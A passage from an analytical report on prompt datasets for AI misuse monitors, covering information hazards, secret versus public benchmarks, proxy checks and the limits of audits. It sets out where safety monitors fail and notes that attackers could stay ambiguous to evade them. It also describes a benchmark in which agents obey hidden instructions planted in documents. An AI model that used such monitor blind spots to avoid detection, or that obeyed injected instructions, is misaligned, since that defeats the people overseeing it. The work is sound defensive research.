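*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) describes several ways true information can do harm, and three apply to a file of dangerous prompts. A data hazard is specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general approach that a capable person could develop without further help. An attention hazard comes from pointing to something already public. Attackers have many methods to choose from, and a list of the ones that worry experts shortens their search.

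Most of the data hazard is in the answers, so a company can reduce it by storing prompts without replies, though a monitor that reads replies needs examples of those too. Removing replies does little about the other two hazards, because a question can reveal an idea even without an answer, and an expert's "harmful" label confirms that the idea is worth pursuing.

The qualities that make a dataset good for training also make it more useful to a thief. Engineers want examples from every stage of an attack, labels from real experts, and hard negatives, which are harmless items that differ from the harmful ones only in the detail that matters. Anyone who compared the two could see which details the experts consider dangerous. Bostrom argues more generally that the better defenders identify their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy.

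Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, suggest judging how hazardous a piece of information is by how much harm it makes possible beyond what widely available information already allows. Many dangerous projects require several pieces of information, and the piece that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous. A single piece matters less while many others are unknown. By this standard, one weapons question is usually a small hazard, but a thousand questions that cover a whole project could be a large one, even if a reviewer would approve each separately.

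The hazard also depends on who the likely attackers are. Lewis and colleagues argue that a few sophisticated attackers probably know the easily discovered facts already, so defenders lose little by sharing them. Sharing is riskier when there are large numbers of unskilled attackers, because many of them would never find even the easy facts on their own. AI companies worry a lot about novices, so they have reason to be careful with fairly ordinary information.

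Some biosecurity specialists favor strict limits on demonstrations as well as on publication. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises people who find weaknesses in the software that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Like a misuse monitor, that software looks for dangerous requests among harmless ones. The paper recommends taking as few steps as possible toward an actual biological hazard when demonstrating a problem, and leaving any laboratory work to professionals, probably under security classification. For an AI monitor, the equivalent would be to stop once a test shows that a type of request gets through, without collecting working answers.

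### Three disputes in biology

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Lewis and colleagues' clearest example is from 2013, when researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralize. At their request, a journal let them publish without releasing the genetic sequence, because there was no treatment yet.

Restricting access to the bacterium seemed responsible, but it severely limited the number of groups who could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received samples, their results contradicted the original claims about the sequence and showed that an existing antitoxin worked after all. By limiting access, the researchers had made it harder to discover that the danger was smaller than they thought.

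A company that reports a detection rate on secret prompts asks for similar trust. Its labels may be wrong or its harmful prompts too obvious, and outsiders who can't read the prompts have little chance of noticing.

Lewis and colleagues don't conclude that openness is always better. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations published a paper on an altered mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice. People feared that someone could make smallpox resistant to its vaccine in the same way. Critics thought the paper should never have been published, while defenders said it had shown that vaccines alone would not be enough and had prompted work on drugs. Lewis and colleagues would require a stronger justification for disclosing the mousepox work than for disclosing the toxin, because the worst case is a threat to civilization rather than a new weapon of terror.

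The third dispute began in 2011, when two teams found that H5N1 bird flu could become transmissible between mammals. A US advisory board recommended against publishing their papers. The papers might have helped an attacker make a dangerous strain, but health agencies would also have learned from them which mutations to look for in wild birds. Keeping the results secret would therefore have made a natural pandemic harder to anticipate.

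Public arguments of this kind also draw attention to the results that experts consider most dangerous. Bostrom notes that an enemy who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. Lewis and colleagues therefore want researchers to consider the hazard before they do the work. For a proxy dataset, that would mean deciding who will have access before anyone writes the prompts.

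People who withhold information can also benefit from keeping it secret. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that people with access to secrets owe much of their power to that access and so, unsurprisingly, regard publication as dangerous. Bostrom agrees that outsiders often have reason to be skeptical. An AI company has a more ordinary conflict of interest, since it can publicize a good score on a secret test without any competitor or critic being able to check it.

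### What sanitizing costs

A public, sanitized test avoids the problem of trust, but it may measure the wrong thing, and it becomes less useful once models have trained on it. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) explains the problem in tests of hacking ability. If a task was in the training data, a model may solve it from memory. If the solution is online, the model can look it up, but cutting off internet access makes the test less realistic, because real attackers have that access. Young suspected that some guard models had a similar advantage on public prompts.

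Secrecy leads to duplication. When developers can't use one another's realistic prompts, each has to write its own, and the number of hazardous collections grows. Suppose ten companies each have a 2% chance of a leak in a given year, and the leaks are independent:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%

The 2% figure is invented, but the effect holds generally. A shared collection would give thieves only one target, but more people would have access to it and a leak might reveal more.

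Sanitizing can also fail without anyone noticing. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* reports that in 2015 the United States discovered it had sent out live anthrax, which was supposed to be inactivated, in 575 shipments to eight countries over a decade. A badly sanitized set of prompts is far less dangerous than live anthrax, but people who thought it was safe would be just as likely to relax their precautions.

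### A secret test with a public sample

The industry association MLCommons keeps the main prompts of AILuminate, a large test, confidential. The test checks whether chatbots give unacceptable replies in 12 categories, including indiscriminate weapons and child sexual exploitation. It grades whole systems, so a good result may come from the model's refusals, a filter or both.

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes 24,000 English prompts, split evenly between an official set and a practice set. The official set is secret. Only a tenth of the practice set, about 1,200 prompts, is public, and developers can request the rest. The secrecy is meant to discourage overfitting, in which a developer tunes a system to prompts it has already seen. Ghosh and colleagues do not claim that the prompts themselves are dangerous.

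Both sets are random draws from the same pool, so a system that does clearly better on the practice set has probably been tuned to it. If the true rate of unacceptable replies is 1% on both sets, and the prompts are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

√(2 × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 12,000) ≈ 0.13 percentage points

A difference of more than about 0.25 points would therefore be unlikely to occur by chance. But this comparison can't show how well either set represents real requests, because any weakness in the pool affects both. The withheld WMDP questions did test part of the hazard gap.

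Contractors supplied all of AILuminate's prompts. Ghosh and colleagues say that privacy rules and the nature of the prompts would make it almost impossible to use recorded requests from real users. They compared the lengths of their prompts with those of real chatbot users, and 15 volunteers each checked 30 to 50 prompts for realism. Their appendix lists a fuller comparison with prompts from a production system as a possible safeguard that was not adopted. Some prompts include simple excuses, such as claiming to be a safety researcher, but none represents an expert attacker who adapts after a refusal.

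MLCommons also keeps secret the details of its automatic judge, a group of language models that decides whether each reply is acceptable. A developer with a copy could use it as a filter and get a perfect score without having a perfectly safe system. Ghosh and colleagues say the judge's mistakes are the largest source of error they have observed, and that it is more likely to mark a safe reply as harmful than to miss a harmful one. Human raters check a small share of its verdicts, but outsiders have to trust both the judge and the questions without seeing them.

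The official prompts are not completely secret from the companies being tested, because MLCommons tested some systems through their developers' online interfaces, which meant sending the prompts to the developers' computers. MLCommons has reserve prompts that it can swap in if it suspects overfitting.

### Who can see what

The table compares this arrangement with three others.

| Arrangement | Who can read the prompts | What outsiders see | Gaps that remain |
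|---|---|---|---|
| Public proxy set, such as WMDP | Anyone | Everything | Hazard, style and intent |
| Confidential test, such as AILuminate's official set | MLCommons, its contractors and, in part, the tested companies | Grades and a sample of practice prompts | Style and intent, and probably hazard |
| Testing inside government, such as NNSA's secret tests of Claude | People with clearance | Very little | Style and intent |
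| Sharing among vetted companies, for example through the Frontier Model Forum | Members, if they agree to share prompts | Whatever the members publish | Depends on what they share |

Government testers can come closest to closing the hazard gap between test prompts and real requests because they can ask the questions that worry them. They are still experts doing a job, so their prompts may not resemble those of an amateur who wants a weapon. Outsiders also learn the least from this arrangement; the NNSA partnership, for example, gave the public only three percentages.

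Sharing among companies could reduce duplication, and of the four arrangements, only this one might narrow the intent gap, since several companies together may have enough confirmed cases of misuse to be useful. But the privacy terms that stop a company's own staff from reading conversations would also limit what the company could share. Anthropic promised to share its method through the Forum, and another company can copy that method without seeing any of the prompts.

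Lewis and colleagues suggest checking the identity of people who want access to hazardous information, as a compromise between publication and secrecy. A dataset's owner could let a few independent researchers read the prompts and publish their findings. This would help with trust but not with the style or intent gap, because the prompts would stay the same.

### What US guidance says about stand-ins

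The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers proxies in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), its voluntary guidelines for AI developers. The guidelines are a second public draft, and no final version seems to have followed. They deal with testing what models can do and whether attackers can get past their safeguards, but give no specific advice on choosing training data for a monitor.

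NIST describes a "safe proxy" as a task that is less dangerous than the real one but requires the same abilities. For example, testers might measure whether a model can help someone make a harmless virus that is technically similar to a dangerous one. For chemical and biological tests, NIST suggests asking scientific and national security experts whether the proxy is good, writing down the assumptions behind it, and using several proxies rather than one.

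Harmless substitutes work less well for monitors than for tests of skill. Making a harmless virus requires the same skills as making a dangerous one, so success at one is evidence about the other. But a monitor is supposed to respond differently to harmless and dangerous requests, so a harmless substitute may lack what the monitor should detect.

NIST also advises that a proxy task for red teamers should be at least as easy to achieve as the real harm, taking the safeguards into account. If skilled testers fail at the proxy task, attackers would probably fail to cause the real harm. The same logic can apply to detection, but the test prompts must be at least as hard to detect as real requests. A monitor that catches those prompts should also catch more obvious ones. Anthropic's nuclear test used clear examples, so it probably overstated how well the monitor would catch real requests.

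NIST suggests that companies can often publicly describe their general methods, the broad types of attacker they considered and how they chose their experts. It recommends more care with detailed scenarios, newly identified routes to harm and information about specific pathogens. It also tells organizations to consider how separate pieces of information might combine, a concern Lewis and colleagues raise too.

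### Why the balance differs by field

In practice, nuclear prompts are kept more secret than hacking prompts, because much nuclear knowledge is classified and much material on hacking is already public. The opposite might seem sensible because, as Lewis and colleagues point out, one person could exploit a flaw in banking software, while only large, state-like groups could build a nuclear weapon even with perfect knowledge.

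A dataset of well-known hacking requests adds little to what an attacker can already find, so there is a good case for publishing most of it. Details of an unpatched software flaw are an exception, at least until a patch is widely installed. Keeping some ordinary hacking prompts private would still help developers keep the test fair, as Gekker and colleagues' argument about memorized tasks implies.

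The law largely determines whether a company can share nuclear weapons examples. The company can't publish classified prompts or show them to independent researchers who lack clearance, however useful their scrutiny would be.

Biology is the hardest case because much of the research is public, the worst outcomes are extremely bad, and, according to Lewis and colleagues, no clear line separates safe information from dangerous information. Even knowing how a common medicine works could help someone trying to make a pathogen resist it. The specialists who favor restriction have a strong case for withholding detailed answers and complete, expert-labelled collections of questions.

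Developers have a much weaker case for withholding basic facts about a test than for withholding the dangerous examples themselves. A breakdown of missed requests by topic could show attackers where to try, but the number of prompts, who labelled them and the overall error rates would rarely help anyone build a weapon. Anthropic did not publish the number of harmful prompts in its nuclear test, and it is hard to see how that number could be an information hazard.

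## How a proxy dataset can be checked

Secrecy limits who can check a proxy dataset, but companies and researchers have published several kinds of check. The table compares what seven of them can reveal about the hazard gap (how dangerous the requests are), the style gap (how they look) and the intent gap (who is asking, and why).

| Check | Hazard gap | Style gap | Intent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
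| Scoring a withheld hazardous set | Yes, up to the danger of the withheld items | No, if the same people wrote both sets | No |
| Expert review of labels | Partly: finds wrong labels, not missing topics | No | No |
| Holding out whole datasets | Only if the held-out set is more dangerous | Yes, mixed with differences in topic and labelling | No |
| Sanitized or refused twins | Partly: shows whether the monitor responds to the harm | Partly: shows reliance on wording | No |
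| Silent running on real traffic | No | For harmless requests | Only where harmless users look suspicious |
| Unannounced red-team tests | Yes, if testers may ask dangerous questions | Partly: people write the prompts | Partly: testers do not need the answers |
| Comparing training sources on one deployment test | For the kinds of misuse in the test | Yes | Partly: real users, but labels based on text |

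Only a withheld set, like the 122 questions kept back from WMDP, directly compares mild items with more dangerous ones. Expert review is less direct, but all the other checks depend on it to some extent, because a detection rate means little if the labels are wrong. Some tests also leave out the items hardest to label. In the Reflection AI study, the labelling workflow gave no verdict on uncertain passages, and Alfano and colleagues excluded them from both training and evaluation. Their detection rates therefore don't cover the most ambiguous activity, and a careful attacker would probably try to keep their activity ambiguous.

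Testing on held-out data works only if the whole dataset is absent from training. Fomin describes an earlier detector, TaskTracker, whose developers tested it on unseen types of attack but took the training and test texts from the same datasets. Official test splits have the same problem. Fomin's Llama probe had an AUROC of 0.997 on official test splits and 0.912 on datasets it had never seen. Datasets in which every prompt has the same label are only part of the cause. Among five datasets that mix harmful and harmless prompts, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower when the dataset was absent from training.

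Comparing training sources is fair only if the test is the same and the training sets are about the same size, as in the Reflection AI study. Deshpande and colleagues took similar care when they compared original and synthetic examples of bad replies. For unfaithfulness, they used 681 bad examples from each source. The check needs labelled conversations from a deployed system, but a company usually builds a proxy dataset because it doesn't have enough of those conversations. Reflection AI could do the check for hacking, but nobody seems to have done it for nuclear or biological weapons.

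Anthropic used expert review, real traffic and unannounced red teaming to check its nuclear classifier, but none of these produced a detection rate for real misuse.

### Requests that the model refuses

Researchers can test what a monitor responds to by using twins, which are copies of examples with one part changed. Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful words in requests but kept their form, and their probes still flagged most of the altered requests. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) instead keeps the request and changes the reply, so that an AI agent that is about to do something harmful refuses.

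The researchers started with 582 harmful tasks from an existing dataset, each split into innocent-looking steps so that no single request would reveal the goal. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, wrote the agent's replies and invented the results of its commands. Another language model then marked the first point where the agent committed to anything harmful. To make a twin, the researchers kept the conversation up to that point and had Gemma write a refusal in place of the agent's next step. This gave 548 twins, because some conversations had no such point marked at the time. The researchers also made twins with later refusals, either when the agent reached the user's final goal or at a random turn in between, which brought the total to 1,644.

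The researchers set each monitor's threshold to flag at most 10% of ordinary harmless conversations. Each prompted monitor in the table followed one of three instructions: rate the agent's latest message alone, rate its latest action in light of the whole conversation, or rate the overall intent of the tasks so far. These monitors gave scores from 1 (safe) to 10 (malicious). GPT-5.6 Luna is an OpenAI model. Llama Guard 4 is Meta's guard model, and the researchers converted its scores to the same scale.

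| Monitor | Harmful conversations detected | Twins flagged, refusal at first harmful step | Twins flagged, refusal at final goal | Average score of the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, latest message | 80.7% | 28.1% | 65.0% | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4, action in context | 95.3% | 46.9% | 82.7% | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4, overall intent | 97.5% | 95.1% | 97.1% | 9.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, latest message | 90.0% | 32.1% | 73.7% | 1.0 |
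| GPT-5.6 Luna, action in context | 96.1% | 34.5% | 79.9% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, overall intent | 96.7% | 81.8% | 92.0% | 8.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 83.4% | 30.7% | 71.0% | 1.0 |

On most models, the monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of the twins in which the agent refused at the first harmful step, three to five times the rate allowed on ordinary conversations. The monitors with the lowest rates also missed many harmful conversations. One using Mistral Small flagged 3% of these twins and detected 35% of the harmful conversations.

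These monitors correctly gave the refusals nearly the lowest possible score. Their false alarms came earlier, in the text that each twin shares with its harmful original. The researchers reused the original scores for that text, so every early flag on a twin is also an early flag on the harmful conversation. Roughly half of the harmful conversations that Gemma "detected" when judging actions in context were flagged before the agent did anything marked as harmful. An ordinary detection rate counts these early flags as successes.

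The monitors that judged overall intent had a different problem, because they usually flagged the refusal itself. When an agent declines tasks because they look like fraud, it says so, and a monitor checking for bad intent can treat that statement as confirmation.

It is debatable whether a flag on a twin is a mistake. The user did ask for something harmful, and a company looking for people who attempt misuse would want to know. Pramod and colleagues also examined 21 early flags from harmful conversations, at a slightly different threshold. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message, which their labelling rules did not count as harmful. Two were on steps that were already harmful, and only one had no good reason behind it. They acknowledge that there are grounds for suspicion in these cases, but object that flagging a request the agent is about to refuse prevents nothing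 and uses up reviewers' time.

Flagging refused requests would take up little of reviewers' time, at least with these thresholds. If 200 of a service's million conversations are refused attempts at misuse, a monitor that flags half of them adds 100 flags, compared with about 100,000 from the 10% false-alarm rate allowed on ordinary conversations. A stricter limit on false alarms would make refused requests a larger share of the flags, but most of these monitors couldn't meet one. In five of six tests of the main Gemma monitors, no threshold kept false alarms to 2% while still flagging anything.

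A second set of conversations in the benchmark suggests that monitors can tell refused attacks from successful ones. In each conversation, a document or email contains a hidden instruction, which the agent either obeys or ignores. The harmless conversations are therefore all refused attacks, and the researchers used them to set the thresholds. When Gemma judged actions in context, it detected 99.7% of the obeyed instructions while flagging no more than 10% of the ignored ones. This task is easier because the agent does nothing suspicious beforehand. When Gemma judged overall intent, its AUROC was 0.52, about the same as guessing, because the malicious instruction is present in both cases.

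The benchmark is itself a proxy dataset. Gemma wrote all the agents' replies and all the refusals, and language models chose the point where harm begins. When a second model labelled 40 of the conversations, the two models picked exactly the same message 67.5% of the time. To check their data, Pramod and colleagues tested whether three findings from earlier research reappeared, and all three did. One was that monitors that read the whole conversation do better than those that read one message at a time. The researchers accept that this shows only that the synthetic conversations preserved some known patterns, and that their new findings still depend on the synthetic data.

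### Misses that nobody sees

None of the seven checks lets a company count the misuse its monitor misses in real traffic. The company can count false alarms by reading the conversations the monitor flagged, but the misses are among the unflagged ones, which nobody labels.

Harmless conversations are easy to find, so false-alarm rates are easy to measure. Alfano and colleagues tested three prompted classifiers on 3,217 ordinary programming sessions, and none flagged any session at the strict setting. This puts their false-alarm rates on such sessions below about 0.12%. Showing that their miss rates are similarly low would require thousands of conversations known to be harmful.

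Tests with a known number of harmful items, such as withheld questions or red-team prompts, use items written for the test. Real traffic contains misuse, but the company doesn't know how much. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their classifier silently on Claude traffic, they learned how often it would have refused a query, but not what it missed. The deployment conversations in the Reflection AI study come closest to an exception because they are real and labelled, but harm is so common in them that they are unlikely to be a random sample of ordinary traffic.

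### Random audits

Reading a random sample of all conversations works when harm is common but fails for rare misuse. If 20 conversations in every million are harmful and reviewers read 10,000 at random:

harmful conversations expected in the sample = 10,000 × 20 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.2

chance that the sample contains none = e^(−0.2) ≈ 82%

The sample would contain even fewer misses. A monitor that detects half of the harmful conversations misses ten per million, so the reviewers would have about a 10% chance of finding one. If the monitor detects 95%, the chance would be about 1%. The audit will probably find nothing in either case, so finding nothing is hardly any evidence that the monitor is good.

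Estimating a detection rate of around 50% to within ten percentage points would take about 96 harmful conversations, and reviewers would have to read 4.8 million conversations to find that many. Reading them at one minute each would take 80,000 hours.

Companies use random samples for other purposes. Sharma and colleagues, for example, measured extra refusals on 5,000 randomly sampled conversations. If 20 in every million conversations were harmful, a sample of that size would contain 0.1 harmful ones on average.

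Auditors can improve an audit by oversampling the conversations that a monitor has flagged. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes such an audit of an automatic scanner that looks for problems in benchmarks for AI agents. The researchers expected true problems to be rare, so they aimed to have people review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. They had difficulty finding the 100 confirmed problems they wanted, and their estimates of how many problems the scanner caught remained imprecise.

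This method would help less with rare misuse. The extra harmful examples come mostly from the flagged pile, so the monitor has already caught them. The misuse it missed is still just as rare in the unflagged pile, with about ten cases in 999,000 requests if the monitor detects half of the misuse.

### Summaries of traffic

Another approach is to have a language model read the conversations and show people only a summary. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for doing this. A model notes the topic and other features of each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio then groups similar conversations, has a model write a title and description for each group, and arranges the groups in a hierarchy that staff can browse. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

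Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, and it assigned 94% to the right category. In ordinary use, Clio discards groups of conversations that come from too few people. For safety work, Anthropic drops that rule and lets a small number of authorized staff trace the results to individual accounts. Clio excludes some customers whose data Anthropic has agreed not to keep, so it would miss any misuse by them.

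Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for mistakes by Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. They took a random sample of conversations and had Claude rate each one from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. Then they compared the average rating in each group with the share of conversations the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71.

The disagreements between the classifiers and Claude were more useful. The classifiers often flagged groups of conversations that Claude rated as harmless, including requests for help with résumés, programming questions related to security, and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. They often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, which Claude rated as harmful. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a group about writing extremely sexual and violent novels, and 31% in a group about unrestricted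 role-play on sensitive themes.

This seems to be one of the few published measurements that bears on misses in real traffic. But 31% is not a detection rate, because some conversations in the group may have broken no rules. The team also treated Claude's ratings as correct, so the comparison would not show any harm that both Claude and the classifiers overlooked. The examples also come from a kind of misuse common enough to form a group.

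Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio can't prove a behavior is absent and isn't useful for finding rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse. Twenty weapons conversations in a million, asking about different things in different ways, would probably never form a group. Claude's individual ratings don't solve this problem either, because a model that wrongly rated 0.1% of harmless conversations as dangerous would produce about 1,000 false alarms per million, and the ten real misses would be mixed in with them.

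Clio is better at finding misuse spread over many accounts. It found a network of automated accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same subject. No single conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinating, and removed them. A monitor that scores one conversation at a time would have had nothing to flag, however good its training data. Anthropic also used Clio to look for unexpected problems after releasing a model that could operate a computer, and before the 2024 US elections.

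The hierarchical summarization that Anthropic later used with its nuclear classifier can't find misses, because it reads only flagged conversations.

### Drift alarms and threat reports

A company can also watch for changes in its traffic without labelling anything, by using a drift alarm, which compares a classifier's recent scores with those from an earlier period and goes off if they look different. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tested such alarms on safety classifiers. With a nominal false-alarm allowance of 30%, two of them detected every attack campaign in the test. Of these two, the one that went off at a lower rate of attacks also raised more false alarms.

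Setting such an alarm is difficult. A third one raised 87 false alarms in 90 trials, far more than its allowance. The number fell to eight after the researchers changed how they set its threshold. Even a well-set alarm detects only a change in the traffic. It can't be used to count the misses, and ten missed conversations in a million would be too few to change the overall pattern of scores.

Companies also publish reports on misuse they have found. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write more engaging messages in more natural English. One network, which often targeted American men in their 40s who worked in medicine, approached people by replying to social media posts about golf. These cases are good evidence of what real misuse looks like. They also show how wide the intent gap can be, because a friendly message about golf contains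 nothing harmful and a language model asked to invent dangerous requests would be unlikely to produce one.

Threat reports can't provide a detection rate, because they cover only the misuse that somebody found. If a company reports twice as many cases as the year before, there may have been more misuse, or the company may have become better at finding it.
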